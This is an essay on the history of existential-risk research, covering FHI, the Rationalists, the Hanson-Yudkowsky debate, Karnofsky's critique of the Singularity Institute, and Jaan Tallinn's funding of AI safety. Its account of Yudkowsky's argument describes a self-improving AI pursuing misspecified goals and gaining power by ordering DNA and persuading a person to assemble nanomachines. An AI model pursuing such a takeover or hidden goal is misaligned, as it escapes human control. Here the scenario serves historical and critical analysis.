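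*The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) describes how some of the money reached Bostrom. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, who shared Bostrom's interest in human enhancement, told him what Martin was planning, and Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraising office. People at FHI used to say that Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner. Bostrom doesn't remember a single turning point, and Martin died in 2013, so nobody can confirm the story.

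Accounts of the gift's size differ. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) put it at £60 million, or $100 million, two months after Oxford received it. McBain says Martin gave $150 million in 2005, and Ough says more than £70 million.

The dollar figures are easy to reconcile. Oxford Martin School's *Challenge success* describes an original endowment of $100 million and a later pledge of $50 million. Newman (2010), in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*, explains that Martin made the second pledge on condition that other donors matched it, and that thirty did so within a year. McBain therefore gives the right total, $150 million, but the wrong date. Ough's figure matches neither the first gift nor the total at the exchange rates of the time. Ough may have converted the first gift at the rates of recent years, when the pound was weaker and $100 million was worth roughly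 £70 million to £80 million, but this is a guess.

Martin's money created a school for research on the future, with projects on subjects from ageing to vaccines, and very little of it went to FHI. Ough describes FHI's share as a small grant that would pay a few people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers, including Anders Sandberg from the Extropians. Sandberg and Bostrom both lodged in the house of Derek Parfit, who had published his argument about extinction two decades earlier.

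The new institute's early research was mainly about the ethics of human enhancement rather than existential risk. One of its largest projects was a European Union study of ways to improve thinking, and it also held a workshop on copying brains into computers. These were transhumanist subjects, now being studied at Oxford. Some of the staff also wrote about catastrophes during this time, which they were unusually free to do because they didn't have to teach.

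Leslie's book on extinction was better known than anything Bostrom had published by 2005, but Leslie had no staff. FHI could hire people and lend them Oxford's name. Bostrom told McBain that a university "with a more marginal reputation" might have been less confident about funding such work.

### Volcanologists and AI writers in one book

In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the Serbian astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Martin Rees wrote the foreword. The geologist Michael Rampino wrote the chapter on supervolcanoes, and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote about whether particle accelerators could destroy the world. Other chapters covered comets, pandemics, climate change, nuclear terrorism and totalitarian government. Hanson wrote about social collapse, and Yudkowsky contributed two chapters, one of them on AI.

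The editors grouped the dangers by cause, whereas Bostrom's "bangs" and "whimpers" had grouped them by outcome. Beard and Torres list three main parts: risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. Grouping by outcome would have required every contributor to start from Bostrom's view of what humanity is for. With grouping by cause, an expert on volcanoes could say how often large eruptions happen and how much they cool the climate without having any opinion about posthumanity.

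The broader subject included dangers that Bostrom had earlier left out. His 2002 paper excluded supervolcanoes, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts from its list of "bangs" because they seemed too unlikely to cause human extinction. All three appear in the 2008 book. An eruption that ruined harvests for several years could kill an enormous number of people without threatening the species.

Yudkowsky, who had no degree, gained the most from the arrangement. His chapters appeared alongside a Nobel laureate's, and other academics could cite them as part of an Oxford book. But while Rampino could use layers of ash to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, Yudkowsky had no record of past superintelligences to study. It would have been a mistake to trust the two men's chapters equally just because they were in the same book.

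Beard and Torres point out that sorting dangers by cause also has a drawback. It works well when a disaster has one trigger or a few, which researchers can look for ways to remove, but less well when several things go wrong together. If a volcanic winter started a famine and the famine started a nuclear war, each expert would have written about one part of the disaster and perhaps nobody about the whole. Even so, the book gave specialists a place to publish on the subject without having to call themselves transhumanists, which the 2002 paper had not done.

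### Dung beetles

Bostrom often justified this work by pointing out how little of it there was. In 2002 he wrote that scholars had produced more work on "the life-habits of the dung fly" than on existential risks. In 2013 he reported that a search of Scopus, a database of academic papers, had found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction.

Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and added some related terms. *Endgame Philosophy* also gives results from JSTOR, a collection strongest in the humanities and social sciences.

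| Search term | Scopus | JSTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 100 | 66,809 |
| Dung beetles | 2,103 | not given |
| Genocide | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| Extinction | 138,280 | 134,089 |

Bostrom's comparison still held for his own two search terms. Papers on dung beetles outnumbered papers on human extinction by at least 18 to 1 in 2013 and by 21 to 1 in 2020, even though the number of papers on human extinction had at least doubled. Both databases had only a little over 100 results for "existential risk".

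The JSTOR figure for human extinction is probably misleading, which makes it a weaker reply than it looks. It is hard to believe that scholars have written about 50% more on human extinction than on genocide. JSTOR searches the full text of articles, and the search may well have counted any article that contained both "human" and "extinction", such as a study of how human hunters killed off the mammoths. Schuster and Woods acknowledge a similar problem with the Scopus count for "extinction", which psychologists also use to mean the fading of a learned response.

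Their better point is that Bostrom chose his search terms narrowly. A physicist who models nuclear winter or a doctor who studies pandemics is working on a danger from his list, even if the paper never mentions "human extinction". Bostrom knew this, at least about nuclear war. In 2002 he wrote that there was already a vast literature on reducing that risk and that he had nothing to add to it. The beetle comparison is fair evidence that few academics studied extinction as a subject in itself, but poor evidence that they neglected its possible causes.

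Genocide is a harder case. Schuster and Woods argue that it belongs in the field because its perpetrators try to remake humanity permanently by destroying some ways of being human. They also consider Bostrom's description of past atrocities as "mere ripples" callous. His definition marks a real difference between the death of a people and the death of everyone, but someone can keep it and still think Schuster and Woods have found a serious gap. Part of the 2008 book is about hostile acts, and historians of genocide know the most about how people come to plan the extermination of others.

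## What did the Rationalist community add?

Eliezer Yudkowsky had drafted both of his chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* by 31 August 2006, nearly three months before he and Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias. One chapter is about AI and the other is about the mistakes people make in judging large risks. The Rationalist community grew out of the blog's readers, so it can't have produced the arguments in either chapter, but it gave them a much larger audience and some of their best critics.

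### Two blogs and an Oxford institute

Hanson published the blog's first posts on 20 November 2006, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias*. Three days later another blogger announced the launch in *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), naming Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hal Finney among the founders and calling the blog part of FHI. A reader's post from the following March, *Overcoming Bias* (2007), says FHI hosted the blog. Hanson recalls that he began blogging at about the time he became a research associate at FHI, a position he held until the institute closed.

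Overcoming Bias' *About* says that the blog lists several organisations as "supporting" it, but that none has paid the bloggers to write it or necessarily agrees with them. FHI therefore seems to have lent the blog its name and perhaps little else. Still, the connection was public from the first week, and it shows that FHI came before the Rationalists' first meeting place and helped to launch it. This evidence does not cover LessWrong.

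A few dozen people wrote for Overcoming Bias, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. In early March 2009 Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong, a new site where readers could publish their own posts and vote on other people's. He brought his old essays and arranged them by theme into "sequences", which newcomers were supposed to read in order. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog.

The two men had different reasons for writing about bias. Hanson argued that reducing it should come before any other cause. Econlib (2007), an economics blog, summarises his reasoning: if you have a cause, other people probably disagree with you, and they are right more often than you think, so you should first try to reduce the chance that you are wrong. The Econlib blogger didn't accept this argument. Yudkowsky already had a cause, and he wanted people to reason better partly so that they would see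 why AI was dangerous.

### Why teach people to reason?

In his chapter on AI, Yudkowsky tells readers to read the chapter on bias first. He thought biases get stronger when information is scarce, and there was almost no information about superintelligent machines. People who had never studied their own errors would therefore be especially likely to get this subject wrong.

The Rationalists' basic tool was Bayes's rule. Suppose a woman puts the chance that advanced AI is very dangerous at 10 per cent, and then hears a famous computer scientist laugh at the idea. She thinks he would be 95 per cent likely to laugh if the idea were wrong, and 70 per cent likely to laugh even if it were right, because it sounds like the plot of a film. In 1,000 such cases, AI would be dangerous in 100, and he would laugh in 70 of those. He would also laugh in 855 of the other 900. AI is therefore dangerous in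 70 of the 925 cases in which he laughs, so his laughter lowers her estimate only slightly, from 10 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

Her brother trusts experts more, and thinks the scientist would laugh at a real danger only 20 per cent of the time. His estimate falls from 10 per cent to 20 out of 875, or about 2.3 per cent. Both have applied the rule correctly, but they disagree about how far to trust the scientist, which the rule doesn't determine.

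*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes a study of **scope neglect**, the tendency to care about a problem without regard to its size. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds.

| Birds saved each year | Average offer |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
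| 200,000 | $88 |

The usual explanation is that in all three cases people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and offer an amount based on how that picture makes them feel. In another study, a risk of death from drinking water rose 600-fold, but people offered only about four times as much to remove it. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody becomes ten times as determined to prevent a catastrophe when its potential death toll rises from ten million to a hundred million.

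People have limited money, so we shouldn't expect offers to rise in proportion to the number of birds. At four cents a bird, each person in the third group would have had to offer $8,000. But a limited budget doesn't explain why people offered less for 20,000 birds than for 2,000. The study is good evidence that feelings are a poor guide to scale, but it doesn't show how much we should care about people who don't exist yet, which is the hard part of Bostrom's argument about the stars.

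Yudkowsky also used probability theory to argue that extinction is more likely than it feels. People underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 52 per cent. Extinction has many possible causes, so he thought people would underestimate its likelihood in the same way.

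Yudkowsky also warned readers that he might have harmed them by teaching them another bias to accuse people of. In experiments on political arguments, people who knew more were better at finding faults in evidence they disliked, and so their views became more extreme.

### The argument about AI

The second chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), made the case for worrying about AI to readers who had probably never heard of the Singularity Institute.

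1. Intelligence is more powerful than people think. They compare a genius with a fool, when the gap between any human and a mouse is far larger. Humans control the planet because of their brains.
2. An artificial mind need not be anything like a human one. People predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place, and this works because human brains are built alike. The term "AI" covers an enormous range of possible designs, so the same method fails.
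3. We therefore can't tell what an AI will want from what it is able to do. Its goals depend on how people build it.
4. The builders can fail in two ways. They may choose a bad goal, or they may choose a good one and build something that pursues a different goal. A machine trained to value smiling faces might fill space with microscopic pictures of smiles.
5. An AI that can improve itself might become very powerful very quickly.
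6. It wouldn't need an army of robots. It might design proteins, order the DNA by post and persuade someone to mix the ingredients, and so get its first nanomachines.
7. People must therefore learn how to give an AI good goals before anyone builds a powerful one.

Yudkowsky supported the second step with an argument from genetics. If an organ needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only one individual in 1,024 will have the whole set. Evolution can therefore build complex organs only from genes that nearly everyone shares, so all healthy humans have much the same mental machinery. Machines do not share our ancestry, although training them on human writing might make them resemble us in some respects.

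For the fifth step, he used the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each fission set off about 1.0006 others on average, and the reaction doubled every couple of minutes. The corresponding number for an AI that improves itself would be *k*, the size of each gain relative to the one before. If *k* stayed at 0.9994, the gains would never total more than about 1,700 times the first, but at 1.0006 they would grow without limit. A very small change in the program could raise *k* above 1, and the programmers might not anticipate it.

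This is a good reason not to feel safe just because progress has been slow. But Fermi could measure his multiplication factor, *k*, and had calculated beforehand when it would pass one, whereas nobody knew how to measure *k* for AI. The argument also depends on the sixth step, in which the machine finds a way to avoid waiting for factories. Yudkowsky's proteins are only one example of such a shortcut, though the danger would be much smaller if there were none.

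### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI project could suddenly outrun the rest of the world, a possibility they called "foom". MIRI later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson also expected enormous change. He pointed out that the human economy had doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial age. Another jump of similar size might cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, because innovators sell their inventions, copy one another and depend on suppliers. He thought most progress came from many small improvements, too many for any small team to make.

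Hanson's best example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team built computer tools and used them to build better tools, much as an AI would improve itself in an intelligence explosion. The team influenced the whole computer industry but didn't take over the world. Hanson agreed that twenty deep insights, each making an AI twice as effective, would multiply its power by about a million. But he had worked in AI research and saw no sign that there were so many to find.

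Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had sped up only a small part of the team's work, because the engineers still had the same brains, whereas an AI could improve its own intelligence. He also argued from human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and our ancestors shared none of their advantage with other species. An observer who had watched life evolve for billions of years without any species dominating the rest would have been badly wrong to expect this to continue.

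Hanson's case is stronger for the early stages, when an AI still depends on other people's chips, data and discoveries. Yudkowsky's example of the human brain is a weaker counterexample than it looks, since our ancestors took a very long time to dominate the planet and did it largely by sharing ideas. But Hanson's economic history involves only people, so it is weak evidence about what happens when researchers can be copied or rewritten.

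Hanson and Yudkowsky did not persuade each other, and their disagreement affects what people should do. If Hanson is right, an AI with bad goals will face many others of similar strength, and people can partly rely on laws and competition. If Yudkowsky is right, the first team has to get its AI's goals right on the first try.

### What the members feared

LessWrong's reader surveys drew 166 people in 2009, 1,090 in 2011 and 1,195 in 2012. In *2011 Survey Results* (2011), 302 people said they had been there since Overcoming Bias and 196 that they had come through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. About a third of respondents were computer scientists, but only 43 people, or 3.9 per cent, said they worked in AI. This is some evidence against describing the community as one where Rationalists and AI researchers met.

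The surveys also asked which catastrophe was most likely. In 2012 the question was which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100.

| Catastrophe | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% |
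| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Asteroid | 4.2% | 3.6% |

(The published figure for environmental collapse in 2011 is 12.3 per cent, but 145 votes out of 1,090 is 13.3 per cent.)

Engineered pandemics ranked first in both years, and AI fell to third in 2012. So at least five in six readers did not name the danger that Yudkowsky's institute was by then trying to prevent. In 2011, people with stronger ties to the site were more likely to name AI. The survey doesn't show whether the site had persuaded them or whether people who already feared AI were more likely to stay.

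The question probably understates how much readers worried about AI. The median respondent in 2011 expected the Singularity in 2080, and anyone who expected it after 2100 had to choose something else. A catastrophe that kills 90 per cent of people is also different from extinction. FHI asked about both at a conference in Oxford in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, give the participants' median estimates for disasters before 2100:

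| Cause | At least a billion deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |

The participants thought a pandemic was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. They seem to have assumed that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. LessWrong's readers may have held a similar view. If so, the pandemic's lead in the site's surveys is weak evidence of what they thought most likely to cause extinction.

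### Effective altruists and Rationalists

Scope neglect is as good a reason to compare charities as to worry about extinction. Someone who would give $80 to save either 2,000 birds or 200,000 could do far more good by looking for projects that save 200,000. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that saved or improved the most lives per dollar. Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009, and its members pledged a tenth of their income. Ord had written a paper with Bostrom on status quo bias in 2006.

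These groups overlapped with the Rationalists before anyone called them effective altruists. In LessWrong's 2011 survey, 62 per cent of respondents were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. In 2012 Hanson took on Katja Grace, Carl Shulman and Rob Wiblin to help with Overcoming Bias. Shulman had been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, and Wiblin soon had a senior job at an effective altruist organisation in Oxford.

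GiveWell (2010) noticed the similarity early. It wrote in a blog post that people around the Singularity Institute tried to do as much good as possible and considered every option, so their values overlapped strongly with GiveWell's own. It also wrote that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but concluded that the Institute was not a good place to give money.

Most Rationalists didn't donate to the Institute either, even though they shared a website with it. In the 2012 survey, at least three quarters of respondents had given nothing that year to the Institute or to the Center for Applied Rationality, its offshoot for teaching people to reason. The average was $309, so a few people must have given a lot.

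### Karnofsky's criticism

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the institute, and made three objections to the institute's case.

The first was that even a carefully designed "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous. Even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the Institute's proof that its AI was safe, Karnofsky thought switching the AI on would have more than a 90 per cent chance of ending in disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. Cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find a mistake in the proof, or in their definition of "secure".

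His second objection was that the Institute had ignored the difference between a **tool** and an **agent**. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries it out, while a tool only shows it to a person. Google Maps finds the best route but doesn't drive the car, and it has no reason to deceive the driver. Karnofsky thought a very intelligent tool would be much safer than an agent, and could help people work out how to build a safe agent.

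Third, Karnofsky thought the Institute's argument depended on too many things going a particular way. This objection applied Yudkowsky's own lessons about probability to the Institute's work. If an argument has six independent steps and each is 80 per cent likely, the whole argument has only a 26 per cent chance of being right. Yudkowsky had rightly stressed that there are many routes to extinction, but the Institute was working on one route and one remedy. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that its idea of Friendliness would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

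He was just as critical of the organisation. Its staff published little, and someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. He also saw no good evidence that its staff and supporters were unusually rational, as many of them apparently believed. He enjoyed the sequences and agreed with most of them, but thought that writing them was no better evidence of rationality than writing good essays on basketball is of being able to play.

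The surveys had tested one part of this. In 2011, respondents guessed when Newton published his *Principia*. They were 34 per cent confident on average, and 42 per cent were right. In 2012, after Karnofsky's post, they guessed when Thomas Bayes was born. Average confidence was again about 34 per cent, but only about 16 per cent were right, and long-standing members did no better than newcomers. One question a year is a poor test, because everyone may share the same wrong idea about Bayes. Still, these results give no good reason to think that the community had learned to avoid overconfidence.

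Many of the Institute's supporters told Karnofsky that it deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. Karnofsky rejected this argument and pointed out that Yudkowsky did too. This matters because critics often say that the case for worrying about AI depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of future lives, whereas Yudkowsky thought the probability was large.

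Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute, largely agreed with Karnofsky. He wrote that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or mistaken in ways that the Institute had never clearly explained. Yudkowsky replied separately about tools, arguing that a driver can check a route by looking at it, but nobody could check every consequence of a superintelligent plan to cure cancer. To select which consequences to report, the tool would need a model of what people care about, and providing one is much of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

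Yudkowsky was right that tools don't remove the difficulty, though Karnofsky had claimed only that they were safer. A bigger problem for Karnofsky is that people may not be content with tools. He had already answered that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to gain power wouldn't bother with Friendliness theory. But companies have since built AI agents for the more ordinary reason that customers want a machine to do the work as well as describe it.

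In October 2013 Karnofsky was still pressing MIRI's staff about who was doing what, according to a transcript from Open Philanthropy (2013). By 2016 Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, had made advanced AI one of its main priorities, and Karnofsky wrote publicly that he had changed his mind about the danger and about the people who had been warning of it. He remained much less convinced by MIRI's research.

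### Posts instead of papers

Karnofsky was right that the Institute published little academic work. Its academic publications were often chapters in edited books, for which editors usually invite contributors. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote a chapter on the intelligence explosion for a Springer volume. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, another chapter in that volume, opens with the same words as Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter.

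On a blog, unlike in a journal, Hanson and Yudkowsky could answer each other within days, and anyone could join in. Some participants later became researchers. Katja Grace, for example, ran large surveys of AI researchers about when machines might outperform people and how dangerous they might be. But blog posts didn't have to satisfy a referee before publication, and a scientist who thought one was wrong could ignore it.

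Karnofsky posted his criticism only on LessWrong, not on GiveWell's own blog, because he believed everyone who would be interested would see it there. He was probably right about donors, but an AI researcher who had never heard of the site could easily have missed both the Institute's case and the best reply to it.

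## What did Jaan Tallinn do?

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, came across Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. Since 2010 he has spent much of his time taking their argument to people who would never have read the blog. He helped found a research centre at Cambridge and gave well over $100 million to work on AI safety. He also bought shares in companies building the technology he feared. One of them, Anthropic, went public in November 2026, which added billions to his fortune. A few weeks later he told the BBC that the world should stop training new AI models.

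Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia and studied theoretical physics. According to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, he and two classmates wrote the first Estonian computer game released abroad, then the file-sharing program Kazaa, and then Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 for $2.6 billion.

### An argument without bugs

Tallinn gives his fullest account of what happened next in a talk to AI researchers, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has put online without a place or date. He names the physicist Max Tegmark as host, credits the AI company DeepMind with helping to organise the event and thanks the audience for signing an open letter. These details fit FLI's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. He probably wrote the talk before the New Year, because he says that a well-known essay from July 2014 came out "earlier this year".

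In the talk, Tallinn says he found Yudkowsky's writings in 2007 or 2008. They met in March 2009 at a roadside café in California. After four hours, Tallinn thought the main argument was strong enough to take seriously, even though Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute were outside both industry and academia.

Tallinn's other accounts differ a little. In *I invest in AI. It's the biggest risk to humanity*, a 2023 article for Newsweek, he seems to place both the reading and the meeting in 2009, and says the essays convinced him instantly. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, from the same spring, he describes himself as a sceptic until the meeting. The talk, which is the earliest of these accounts, falls between the other two, with the essays making him curious and the conversation persuading him.

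Good's argument for an intelligence explosion persuaded Tallinn. At the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference, Tallinn explained that he checks an argument as he would check a program. He looks for a bug, and if he can't find one, he gives the conclusion some probability. He thinks anything precise enough to turn into code should be judged on its merits, whoever wrote it.

This was a good way to give unknown people a fair hearing, but checking an argument's logic doesn't show whether its premises are true, just as a program with no bugs still gives a wrong answer if someone feeds it wrong numbers. Good's argument works only if the improvements keep coming, and logic alone can't show whether they will. Tallinn became less sure of the details. By 2018 he also took seriously a slower scenario, in which machines match or surpass people without understanding themselves well enough to improve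 quickly. People might still lose control, because they would no longer be the best planners. He said he missed the days when there was "just one fairly crisp idea of what might go wrong".

### A taxi in Copenhagen

Tallinn decided that the argument was sound but that almost nobody influential was listening, apart from the investor Peter Thiel, who was already the Singularity Institute's largest donor. People who judge arguments by their source had no reason to trust this one, so Tallinn began using his reputation from Skype to give it credibility.

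In the summer of 2011, Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge. When Price asked what he was working on, Tallinn replied that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. In his New York Times essay *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), Price writes that he already knew about the idea of an intelligence explosion but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone with "their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business".

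So Price was influenced by who was making the argument, just as Tallinn had hoped. It was reasonable to give Tallinn's opinion some weight, since an experienced programmer should be better than most people at spotting nonsense about computers. But Tallinn's experience was in sending voices and files over the internet, which requires no theory of intelligence. He had also got the argument from Yudkowsky, so although Price trusted him, his endorsement didn't mean that a second person had reached it independently.

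Price then made his own case. Part of it was familiar from Yudkowsky, such as the idea that people control the planet because of their intelligence. He also pointed out that human intelligence evolved under tight limits, since the brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on very little energy, and that machines need not share these limits. He asked anyone who thinks machines will always fall short to say where they must stop. If a machine could do whatever a fish or an early mammal does, that person would have to name something the next animal does that no machine could.

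This is a good reply to people who think AI can never match us, but it doesn't tell anyone how likely a disaster is. Price admitted that he had seen no strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. Several years later he told the journalist Richard Sergay that the risks from AI and from synthetic biology were both "non negligible", and put them at somewhere between nothing and 10 per cent. (Nothing is a negligible risk, so he can't have meant the bottom of that range literally.)

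### The centre at Cambridge

Price already knew Martin Rees, who was then master of Trinity College and had been warning about dangerous technology for years. Price thought he could help connect Rees's circle with Tallinn's. He brought Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, where colleagues queued to shake his hand because Skype had put them in touch with their grandchildren. The three of them founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, though Price was still calling it a project in January 2013.

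Tallinn sometimes jokes that CSER's main contribution has been an answer to the question "existential risks? says who?" He said that the centre's "strategically chosen" name, Cambridge's reputation and a distinguished board of advisers together made it very hard to dismiss the subject because of who was raising it. He doesn't say what the strategy behind the name was, but a "Centre for the Study of" something sounds like an ordinary part of a university.

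Tallinn seems to have understood that a famous institution could get an argument heard but couldn't improve it. In his talk he urged AI safety researchers to write code and build formal models, because people often mistook their work for "post-modernist babbling". He also asked AI researchers to stop dismissing the subject on the grounds that there have always been prophets of doom. He pointed out that physicists had once checked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that nobody thinks they should have kept quiet. He wrongly dated their report, LA-602, to before the first test, but they had looked into the question by then, so his point still holds. AI researchers could still fairly ask for something comparable to the physicists' equations and measured reaction rates.

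CSER's founders didn't start from Bostrom's hopes for posthumanity. Price defined existential risks roughly as catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault", which leaves out asteroids and volcanoes, and he didn't mention lost potential. Not everyone at Cambridge shared Tallinn's main worry. One zoologist told Price he was most afraid of designer bacteria and found the danger from AI far-fetched by comparison.

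This is the clearest case so far of Rationalist writing leading to a new academic institute, since the conversation in the taxi probably wouldn't have happened without Yudkowsky's posts. But the founders took their key term from Bostrom, who had been using it for ten years, and Rees had reached his own conclusions before Overcoming Bias existed. Tallinn originally hoped that CSER would compete with FHI, as Cambridge and Oxford usually do, but he found that the researchers got on too well for that. Their closeness also gave sceptics less reason to treat the two institutes as independent judges of the same question.

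Tallinn had much less success with the very rich. In *Jaan Tallinn*, a 2020 interview on the Manifold podcast, he said Thiel had warned him that trying to recruit wealthy people was pointless. He talked to "about a thousand billionaires or so" anyway, with very little result. That number is probably loose, since there were only about two thousand billionaires in the world in 2020. Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, did take up the cause, but he said they had come to it without him.

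### In the kitchen at DeepMind

In early 2011 Tallinn heard Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, present his research at a conference, and approached him afterwards. He invested in the company that year and later joined its board. He did something similar on a smaller scale with another AI company, Vicarious. He called this "invest-to-be-heard". As a shareholder he could hang around in a company's kitchen and talk about safety to anyone who would listen.

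Over lunch, Hassabis showed Tallinn a video of DeepMind's program playing the Atari game Breakout. The program had taught itself to win by sending the ball behind the wall of bricks. Tallinn was more delighted than he thought he should be. He also thought he was watching a small-scale version of how a disaster might begin, with a machine suddenly showing an ability that nobody expected. He told Manifold that every time DeepMind invented something, he mentally took years off the time remaining.

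In his talk, Tallinn said the method seemed to work. DeepMind had helped to organise the conference, and both companies had signed FLI's open letter. But signing meant supporting research to make AI more reliable and beneficial, which an AI company could do without giving up much. DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 was a harder test of the method. Tallinn took part in discussions that made the promise of an ethics board a condition of the sale, and he wrote in 2023 that this "ultimately failed".

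Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, thinks Tallinn had no influence there. He told the Wall Street Journal that the founders didn't want to listen to Tallinn and didn't, according to *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, ERR's Estonian summary of the newspaper's September 2026 profile of Tallinn. Tallinn, however, had the impression that his concerns resonated with the team. They may have resonated because some of the team already shared them. Shane Legg, one of the founders, was arguing with Yudkowsky about AI safety in 2008, before Tallinn met Yudkowsky. This makes it hard to credit Tallinn with whatever caution DeepMind showed.

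### Grants

Tallinn also funded organisations and projects, supporting between ten and twenty over about a decade by 2018. He gave promising groups a small sum at first and more if they grew. In 2017 he decided to give much more, because he thought it quite likely that the human economy wouldn't survive the arrival of human-level AI, and he saw no point in saving money until it became worthless.

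In recent years he has given mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds. The yearly figures below come from a secondary source, Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn*, so they are less certain than the total, which the Wall Street Journal based on Tallinn's own published list.

| Period | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $51 million | All his giving, 86% of it to AI safety | Longterm Wiki |
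| 2025 | $34.33 million | Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Longterm Wiki |
| Up to September 2026 | About $170 million | All his grants to AI safety | ERR |

If these figures are right, he gave about a quarter of the total in 2024 alone.

In 2018 Tallinn said that almost all the organisations he supported were nonprofits. He argued that someone who tries to do good and make a profit will have to trade one off against the other. He was also scathing about companies that planned to turn basic AI research into a commercial advantage, an approach he said "almost never works".

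### Anthropic

Three years later, in 2021, he led the first large investment in a company with a similar plan, a $124 million round for Anthropic. Dario Amodei and several colleagues had founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, partly because they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving. According to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, which cites CNBC, he didn't expect to make a profit. He turned down a board seat and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run the Singularity Institute, because he wanted someone there who shared his worries.

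Tallinn and Amodei had known each other for a decade. In 2011 they discussed AI risk by phone with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and a transcript survives. ERR reports that Tallinn compared his work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might not be a bomb, and that people's attempts to defuse it might be what was most likely to set it off.

Amodei's answer is also the main objection to Tallinn's investment. Even a new laboratory run by careful people hires researchers, buys computers and releases products, and its rivals have to keep up. Tallinn saw this problem when he invested. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety but that "this is proliferation".

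### Did investing make AI safer?

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Tallinn supported it, but Anthropic and the other AI laboratories he had funded did not sign. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Unlike the 2015 letter, signing this one would have meant giving something up. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He complained that people in the industry were worried in private but avoided doing anything about it in public.

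Tallinn still thought Anthropic was far more careful than its rivals. He said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited to deal with safety problems. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems.

Tallinn usually defends his investments by saying he wants to "displace money that doesn't care". His friends likewise argue that if he hadn't invested in Anthropic, someone less worried about safety would have, according to a *WSJ* report cited by ERR News.

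Suppose Tallinn took the place of a careless investor who was ready to put $50 million into Anthropic. Anthropic would have the same amount of money either way, so Tallinn wouldn't have sped it up. But the careless investor would still have his $50 million, and he might put it into a rival. In that case, Tallinn would have added $50 million to the AI race in exchange for having his own voice at Anthropic instead of a careless investor's.

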